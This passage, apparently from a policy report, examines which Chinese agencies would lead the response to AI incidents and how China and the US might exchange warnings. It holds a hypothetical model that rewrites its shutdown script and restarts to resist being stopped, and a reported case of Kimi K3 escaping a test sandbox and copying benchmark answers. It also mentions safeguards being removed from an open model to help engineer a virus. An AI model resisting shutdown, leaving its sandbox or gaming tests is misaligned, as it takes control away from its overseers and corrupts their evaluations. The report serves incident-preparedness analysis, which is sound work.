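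The CAC would lead, since the plan fairly clearly makes it responsible for cybersecurity incidents. Authorities in Chengdu would normally command the response to an incident of this size. But they can't give orders to a laboratory in Hangzhou, so in practice the CAC would have to coordinate the response across the two provinces.

The police have the next strongest claim to lead, because operators must report suspected crimes to them and a break-in looks like one. However, hacking offences in Chinese law generally require intent, and an AI agent can't be a suspect. If no engineer intended the break-in, the police would probably investigate whether the laboratory had neglected its security duties. They would have a larger role if the victim were a power company, because both they and the energy regulator would then receive the first report.

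The laboratory could stop the agent fastest, by cutting its access. If the laboratory hesitated, the CAC could require it to act under the Cybersecurity Law. MIIT could also have telecoms companies block the addresses the agent was using. MIIT's 2017 measures on internet threats cover threats that may harm the public as well as those that already have, so MIIT could act before the agent harmed a second victim.

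The Reporting Measures don't require the laboratory to warn the delivery company. If the laboratory called only its lawyers on Saturday night, the delivery company might spend all of Sunday looking for a human hacker.

### Case (b): a leading model's weights are stolen

A laboratory in Shanghai finds that someone has spent three weeks copying the weights of its best model to a server abroad. The scenario assumes the laboratory has not released the weights, because anyone could download them if it had.

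The laboratory would learn first if it monitored its outgoing traffic. Otherwise it might find out months later, when a suspiciously similar model appeared elsewhere.

The laboratory would have to tell the police because theft is a crime. It would also have to tell the CAC's Shanghai branch if the incident was at least relatively large, which is hard to judge when the laboratory still has the original weights. MIIT's trial plan for data security incidents fits the case more easily because harm to the company alone is enough for the plan to apply.

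MIIT's plan is based on the principle that whoever manages a business also manages the security of its data. That principle wouldn't settle a dispute between MIIT and the CAC, because MIIT sees the laboratory as a software company while the CAC sees it as a provider of AI services.

In practice, the lead agency would depend on who stole the weights. While the thief was unknown, the CAC would coordinate the response, because the National Emergency Plan makes it responsible for data security incidents on networks. If an employee had sold the weights to a competitor, the police would handle the case. If a foreign intelligence service was behind the theft, the MSS would take over the investigation, because the Counter-Espionage Law makes state security the authority responsible for counter-espionage.

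The MSS would probably look for a foreign link from the start. China Daily reports that the minister, Chen Yixin, has accused foreign intelligence agencies of using web crawlers and data mining to collect key national data and trade secrets. A frontier model's weights could be a Chinese company's most valuable trade secret. The ministry has also taken the public lead in such cases before, as in October 2025, when it accused the American National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time.

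The agencies might disagree about what to do first. The CAC and the laboratory would want to close the security hole at once, but the MSS might prefer to leave it open for a few days and watch the thief. The National Emergency Plan has no rule for settling this, but the Data Security Law puts the central national security leadership body in charge of national decisions on data security. That body is the Party's Central National Security Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, so a serious disagreement would presumably go there.

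No Chinese agency could switch off a copy running abroad. If the copying was still under way, the MSS could order the company to repair a flaw, stop a transmission or suspend a service. Article 36 of the Counter-Espionage Law allows this in urgent cases, but normally requires the ministry to pass such risks on to other departments. If the state had classified the weights as a state secret, separate reporting rules would apply.

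### Case (c): a model helps someone cause an outbreak

A man with some training in biology downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and runs it on his own computer. He makes a virus more transmissible with the model's help and releases the virus. Two weeks later, hospitals in Changsha have 60 patients with an unusual pneumonia.

Doctors would learn of the outbreak first and report it through the disease control system, as the law on infectious diseases requires. They would have no reason to suspect AI. AI's role might come out only when the police searched the man's computer, perhaps weeks later.

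The AI rules would do little to help uncover the incident sooner. The Reporting Measures don't apply, because no computer system was harmed. Providers of generative AI must report users they discover doing something illegal, but a developer can't see what people do with copies of its model on their own machines.

The National Health Commission would lead at first. The National Emergency Plan counts mass illness of unknown cause as a public health incident and puts the commission in charge of health emergencies. Once there was evidence of a deliberate release, the outbreak would also count as a crime and possibly terrorism, and the MPS coordinates the response to major incidents of that kind. The plan tells officials to analyse such overlaps case by case, but it doesn't specify which department should lead. The two agencies could mostly work side by side, with the health authorities treating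 patients and tracing contacts while the police looked for the man.

The Biosecurity Law makes the central national security leadership body, which sits above both of them, responsible for decisions on biosecurity. Of the four cases, this one has the clearest legal route to a body above the ministries.

The CAC wouldn't lead the response, but it is the obvious candidate to deal with the model itself. The developer could switch off its own chatbot within minutes, but that wouldn't affect copies of the model. The CAC could press Chinese download sites to remove the files, but it couldn't remove them from foreign sites or private hard drives.

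Officials could find copies of a large model more easily than copies of a small one. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Global Times article *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026). Few people own enough hardware to run a model that large, so most users would have to rent servers, and officials could ask cloud companies to look for it. The monitoring that Zhang and colleagues propose for self-copying AI might also help. But most of the customers running the model would be ordinary businesses. Cloud companies wouldn't detect a small model running on someone's gaming computer.

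Some Chinese experts think open models are safer than closed ones. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an article by Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. She accepts that open models may be easier to misuse but argues that their transparency helps people detect problems. Her argument is good for flaws that researchers find early, but much weaker after an outbreak, because the developer can't repair the copies that people already have.

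It is also unclear who could order users to delete their copies, or whether the developer would have to report anything after learning from the police that its model had been used. The CAC may not consider engineered diseases part of its remit. When CAC official Wang Lihong mentioned biology in September 2026, she described a risk to research ethics, according to Global Times, but a single remark is weak evidence.

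### Case (d): a model in training resists shutdown

A laboratory in Shenzhen is training a model with access to the tools that manage the laboratory's computing cluster. An engineer orders the training run to stop. The model rewrites the shutdown script and restarts from a saved copy. Two more attempts to stop it fail, but the model hasn't left the cluster and nobody outside has suffered any damage.

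Only the laboratory's staff would know about the incident. According to Outlook India, China hasn't proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated, and instead relies on developers' duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. None of these would normally cover a model that is still being trained.

No rule clearly requires a report. The event has harmed no network, and the rules on generative AI exempt internal development. The best legal basis for requiring one is again Article 60 of the Emergency Response Law, but the laboratory could reply that a failed shutdown inside one building threatens nobody. A careful lawyer would still advise the laboratory to call the CAC, because wrongly staying silent could have far worse consequences than making a needless call.

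No text names a lead agency either. The CAC seems the most likely lead, since the model is running on a network and the CAC has the hotline and CNCERT's technicians. MIIT could also claim the case because it oversees the technology industry, and its AI standards committee has people who work on safety. The police would have little to investigate unless somebody had tampered with the model.

Under the National Emergency Plan, the authorities must start a response as soon as they judge that an emergency is about to occur. At night, that judgement might fall to a duty officer who has never dealt with a frontier model and has only the laboratory's account to go on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies in an emergency should be able to call on pre-vetted outside experts. These experts could also advise the duty officer.

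The laboratory could cut the electricity to the cluster, but it might be reluctant to if it had already spent hundreds of millions of yuan on the training run. The CAC can demand technical measures only in a cybersecurity incident, and the Shenzhen government can ban the use of equipment only in an emergency, so the laboratory could dispute whether either power applied. An informal call from a senior official would probably work faster than using either power. If the laboratory rented its servers, the contract might also allow the owner of the data centre to disconnect them.

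A local government could hesitate to act if it had a financial interest in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues cite the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who argues that the Chinese state's roles as policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator of AI create tensions. If Shenzhen had put public money into the laboratory, it would be deciding whether to stop work it had funded. This conflict of interest is a good reason to involve the central government early.

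### Whether a grave case would stay with the CAC

In a very serious AI emergency, the CAC could plausibly lead by default because the existing system runs through it, or the case could quickly pass to a Party or State Council body above all ministries.

One argument for having the CAC lead is that both national plans already have it coordinate the response to digital incidents. Most reports under the Reporting Measures also go to its provincial branches, so in the first hours it would often know more than anyone else in the central government. Setting up a new body takes time, and there may be little time if an agent is copying itself.

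But these texts also limit what the CAC can do. Article 3 of the Reporting Measures makes it the coordinator of incident reports but doesn't put it in command of the response. The CAC doesn't run hospitals or power stations, and it can't send soldiers. In a particularly major emergency, the Party leadership and the State Council make the decisions. The State Council also sends the team that investigates afterwards, unless the leadership authorises a department to do so.

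Past practice supports the same conclusion for the gravest cases. In January 2020, as Covid-19 spread from Wuhan, the Party leadership set up a central leading group under Premier Li Keqiang. The National Health Commission still ran much of the daily work, but bodies above it made the major decisions. The leadership is very unlikely to treat an AI incident with many deaths as less important.

The newest policy supports both views. In October 2026 the Party leadership and the State Council issued guidelines that repeat Xi's call for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, according to Voice of America's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*. Both institutions signed the guidelines, which suggests that they regard the subject as their own responsibility. However, the guidelines are mainly a programme for industry, with 19 measures on matters such as research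 and data infrastructure, and they leave detailed standards and companies' duties to government agencies.

The CAC would most likely lead first, and a higher body would take over if the damage spread. For digital incidents, this change may make less difference than it seems, because the CAC's emergency office would handle the higher body's daily business and many of the same people would carry out its orders. In the outbreak case, the health authorities and the police would do most of this work instead.

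The higher body might take over too late. In an epidemic, the rising number of patients forces officials to act. The Shenzhen case would have no such number, so the CAC would have to persuade its superiors to step in based on what the model might do next.

### What scholars and expert drafts propose

Chinese scholars have written more about how to regulate AI than about who should command in an emergency. Xue Lan, who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, and two colleagues argue in the journal *Chinese Public Administration* that bureaucratic regulators are inherently limited in how fast they can respond to new technology. According to a summary by Zhang and colleagues, the article matches types of AI risk with regulatory tools. The government could apply the same idea to emergencies by deciding in advance which agency would deal with an escaped AI agent and which with stolen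 model weights.

Expert drafts of an AI law would create a clearer first point of contact. A "model law" published in August 2023 by a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes a national office to oversee AI, which the Shenzhen laboratory would know to call. The office would be less useful in the Changsha outbreak, where the main work is medical. In the theft case, it might become another agency claiming the lead, unless the law defined its relationship with the CAC and the MSS.

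The drafts have no legal force, and it is uncertain whether the government will adopt the idea. Some of the drafters co-wrote a *Science* article that recommends a consolidated AI law to make the rules clearer and more consistent.

A special emergency plan for AI could name a lead agency without a new law. It would bind the ministries, which is enough to settle their competing claims, but it couldn't create new reporting duties for laboratories.

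### Why the AI safety association would advise and not command

The China AI Safety and Development Association seems unlikely to lead the response to an incident. Singer and colleagues conclude that its main functions are to represent China abroad and advise the government. It was launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris, and Fu Ying and others have presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

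The association couldn't run an emergency response room overnight. It is a network of existing institutions, among them Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under MIIT. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research teams or budget. The British institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and now has over 100 full-time employees. The association's listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to be only in English.

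The association's legal position is just as weak. Fu Ying says it has government support, but Singer and colleagues couldn't establish which department supports it and suggest it may be the NDRC. None of the laws and plans on emergencies gives the association a task. If it told the Shenzhen laboratory to cut the power, the laboratory could refuse.

The network's lack of power seems deliberate. According to Singer and colleagues, the network structure lets the government avoid choosing one institution over the others and lets China take part in international discussions without imposing safety requirements on its own developers.

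The association's members could still be very useful. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the Beijing Academy have all tested models for safety, though Singer and colleagues say the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. Some of the people involved also have access to senior officials. Xue Lan advises the State Council, and Xi has sent the computer scientist Andrew Yao a public letter of praise.

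Under the National Emergency Plan, emergency headquarters at every level keep lists of specialists and can appoint a group of experts to advise on decisions and, if necessary, take part in the response. In the Shenzhen case, Yao or an engineer from the Shanghai AI Laboratory could explain to the officials in charge why a model that rewrites its own shutdown script is dangerous, but the officials would still decide what to do.

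Yao and Xue seem to want something stronger. In September 2024 they signed an international statement that urged governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. The association, founded five months later, doesn't yet handle emergency preparedness in China, but Singer and colleagues think it might eventually lead the government to build more of its own capacity to monitor catastrophic risks.

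### The four cases compared

"Text" means a law or plan assigns the role, and "inferred" means the answer is based on past practice or the agency's general duties.

| | (a) Agent breaks into a company | (b) Weights stolen | (c) Outbreak | (d) Model resists shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who learns first | Probably the victim | The laboratory, perhaps late | Doctors | Laboratory staff only |
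| Rule requiring a report | Reporting Measures for the victim, unclear for the laboratory | Duty to report crimes, and the Reporting Measures if the incident is large enough | Law on infectious diseases, with nothing clear for the developer | Possibly Article 60 of the Emergency Response Law |
| Lead agency | CAC (text) | CAC at first (text), then MPS or MSS, depending on the thief (text for their fields, handover inferred) | National Health Commission (text), with MPS once a crime is suspected (text) | CAC (inferred) |
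| Others with a claim | MPS, MIIT | MIIT | CAC for the model itself (inferred) | MIIT, Shenzhen government |
| Body above the ministries | National headquarters, if the agent spreads widely | Central National Security Commission | Central National Security Commission, national headquarters | None clearly, unless officials treat it as a particularly major emergency |
| Who can order a stop | CAC for the laboratory, MIIT for internet addresses | MSS for a transfer in progress, nobody in China for a copy abroad | CAC for Chinese services and download sites, nobody for private copies | CAC or Shenzhen government, both open to dispute |
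| Main gap | Whether the laboratory must report or warn the victim | Who decides between closing the hole and watching the thief | How to withdraw copies of an open model | Whether anyone outside has to know |

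## How China would exchange warnings with other governments

China's incident rules don't require anyone to warn a foreign government about a dangerous AI system. Companies report to Chinese authorities, and telling another country is a political decision. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents, but they have published little about how it would work.

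### Why a domestic report may not be enough

An AI model, its users and its victims can all be in different countries. In June 2026 a model OpenAI was training and testing got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If OpenAI had told only the American authorities, Australia would not have known which system to check.

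The same could happen with a Chinese model. Suppose an AI agent from a laboratory in Hangzhou enters a Malaysian hospital's network and deletes its appointment records. The hospital would see a break-in from Chinese IP addresses and might suspect the Chinese state. The laboratory would know that its agent was responsible, but it might not have to tell anyone, because a Malaysian hospital's losses would hardly count as harm to China's public interest under the Reporting Measures. The Chinese government might therefore know no more than the Malaysian government.

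Even if the agent also harmed people in China, the laboratory's report could stay with the authorities in Zhejiang province unless the incident was at least major.

### Chinese rules on informing foreigners

The Reporting Measures don't mention notifying foreign governments. A short passage in the 2017 Cybersecurity Emergency Plan instructs departments to set up channels for international cooperation, sign agreements and, if necessary, respond to incidents jointly with other countries. This allows officials to contact a foreign government, but the passage sets no threshold or deadline for doing so and doesn't specify who should make contact.

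Other rules make it harder for companies and researchers to give warnings themselves. The 2021 measure on software flaws forbids people who find an undisclosed flaw from sharing it with anyone abroad except the product's supplier. An engineer in Shenzhen who found a dangerous flaw in an American company's AI agent could tell that company, but not the American government.

Article 36 of the Data Security Law also prohibits companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. If the Malaysian police asked the Hangzhou laboratory for the agent's logs, the laboratory would need approval from the Chinese authorities before handing them over. Neither rule would stop the laboratory from telephoning the hospital to explain what had happened.

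### The Kimi K3 case

In August 2026 the world learned from the press that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment. The tester was Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity firm that was using the British AI Security Institute's software, according to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). Reuters later described the environment as the institute's sandbox, which makes it sound as if the institute was running the test. A mistake in the set-up had left the internet connection open, and the model went online and copied the answers instead of solving the tasks. The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* notes that it did not try to break into other companies' websites.

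Frontier announced the escape in a post, which Wired was the first to report, and its chief executive, Yaron Singer, spoke to Bloomberg. The press accounts don't mention a notice from Frontier or Moonshot to any government. Moonshot did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*, and the British institute did not immediately reply to Bloomberg. *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the institute later blamed Frontier's configuration of the software. That article appears to be machine-written and is weak evidence, though The Next Web also attributes the escape to a misconfiguration.

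The British and American governments had already examined the model separately. In July, before the planned release of K3's weights, they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found the model well behind the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. Chinese officials could read this public assessment, so some information about a Chinese model's dangers was crossing borders without a formal channel.

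Moonshot almost certainly had no duty to report the escape in China. Its own systems were intact and the escape had no evident effect on Chinese society or the economy, so this was not a cybersecurity incident under the Reporting Measures. The two-day deadline for reporting software flaws doesn't apply either, because the flaw was in Frontier's test environment. Moonshot could still have sent the CAC a voluntary report.

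Publicity was probably a better warning here than a diplomatic message would have been. Anyone can download K3, so companies worldwide that run their own copies also needed to know. Publicity is much less reliable when a model exists only on its developer's servers, because a foreign government would then depend on the developer or the Chinese authorities to tell it about an escape.

### Contacts between response teams

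Governments usually exchange technical warnings through their national computer emergency response teams. CNCERT belongs to FIRST, the worldwide association of such teams, and to its Asia-Pacific counterpart, APCERT, which holds regular drills. Members typically exchange the addresses of attacking computers, samples of malicious software, and details of flaws and fake websites. They also ask each other for help. If a server in Guangzhou were attacking banks in Thailand, for example, the Thai team could ask CNCERT to have the server taken offline.

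Warnings about AI agents already spread between countries in a similar way. For example, CNCERT's OpenClaw alert reached Thailand, although the alert was public and could have got there without any private contact.

This route would work fairly well for the Malaysian hospital. Its national team could send CNCERT the addresses the agent had used, and CNCERT could trace them to the laboratory. But these exchanges depend on goodwill, and a response team can't speak for its government. If the victim were a military network, an engineer's assurance that the attack was an accident would not be very convincing. The teams' usual messages also have no place for facts specific to AI, such as whether an escaped model is still running elsewhere.

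### What China and the United States agreed

The US-China channel for AI incidents grew out of trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two countries' teams had discussed AI during economic and trade consultations. A few days later, at a summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the channel and a regular dialogue.

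The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's statement, and Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet. The two documents are consistent on the essentials. The larger differences come from later remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

| | Chinese account | American account |
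| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | China-US AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Purpose of the talks | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Incident channel | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents | The same in September. In November Bessent described swift notice of serious incidents involving a country's own models |
| Testing before release | Not in the public summary | Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices |
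| Next exchange | In November | By November |

The White House also claimed that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but China's foreign ministry kept using "AI". The difference is probably only stylistic, since the Trump administration uses "SI" for the technology in general. It could still cause trouble if one side later argued that the channel covered only the most advanced systems.

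Bessent's version is narrower than the September statements in that each government would give notice only of incidents involving its own models. It isn't clear which government would have to notify the other when criminals in one country misuse a model from the other. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that both sides had agreed to establish the channel, which suggests that it was not yet working.

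### Who would answer the call

Neither government has named the officials who would run the channel. Vice-Premier He Lifeng leads the dialogue for China and Bessent leads it for the United States, and preparations were going through the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. When a journalist asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told him to ask the "competent department" without naming it, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026).

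He Lifeng oversees economic policy and trade, while reports of cybersecurity incidents go mostly to the CAC. If his team also ran the channel, the CAC would have to pass the facts to another part of the government before anyone could call Washington. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects both sides would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes or new regulators, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. China's AI safety association has no known staff of its own, so CNCERT looks like a better choice.

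### What would trigger a warning

The two governments have not published a definition of "incident". Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether the term would cover a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash.

Experts who spoke to VOA suggest different triggers for a warning. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She adds that news of an incident affecting the systems that control nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

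Triolo's trigger would cover many more cases than Chan's. An agent that broke into an American company's network and did nothing there would meet Triolo's trigger but not Chan's. Early notice could be valuable in that case, because the American side might otherwise mistake the intrusion for Chinese espionage. Kimi K3's escape would probably meet neither trigger, since the model only fetched answers openly available online.

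Triolo also points out that before the two governments can agree on a threshold for warning each other, both need domestic rules that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. China only partly meets this condition. If an AI system escapes without causing harm, the incident may go unreported, and the government would then be unable to warn others about it.

A warning could also arrive too late. Suppose an agent from a Beijing laboratory causes a major incident in China and also breaks into an American power company. The national CAC might hear of it only five hours after the laboratory did, and officials would then have to decide whether to use the channel. By that time the Americans might have spent most of a working day treating the break-in as an attack by China. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that it is unclear how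 either government would assure the other that such an intrusion wasn't deliberate. A short message sent before anyone knew the cause would help more than a complete report the next day.

### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

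The Chinese account is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The two accounts are compatible, but the military agreement depends on Bessent's word, because the written statements released after the talks omitted it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. The agreement also wouldn't help with a civilian accident, and neither man's reported remarks specify when the incident channel should be used.

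The dialogue between the two teams was a separate event. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported that it would take place on 27 November, although EconoTimes had found no officially announced date ten days earlier. The Taiwanese report appeared before the meeting was due, so it is evidence only that the two sides had planned to meet.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim for the talks was to begin a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future, but thinks cooperation could begin with sharing non-sensitive technical information.

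Distrust could also make the channel useless when it is most needed. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and on his return Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Triolo is more hopeful and thinks an AI channel could remain useful in tense periods, depending on how well it protects sensitive information. A laboratory would be slow to describe its model's weaknesses if it expected the details to reach American intelligence.

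### China's proposals to the rest of the world

In its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, China also called for countries to share information about AI safety threats and develop ways of responding to emergencies. The plan doesn't bind other governments or Chinese companies. It has no threshold for a warning, no deadline and no list of contacts, so governments would need a further agreement before their duty officers could use it.

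At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. Such a body could keep a list of emergency contacts for countries that have no direct channel with China. But its proposed remit was much wider, including helping poorer countries develop and use AI, so emergencies might get little attention.

*What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), an article from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that governing frontier systems depends on technically credible institutions such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Warnings depend on such institutions too, because a government alerted to an escaped model has to decide within hours whether to believe the alert, and it will find that easier if it already trusts the people who examined the model.
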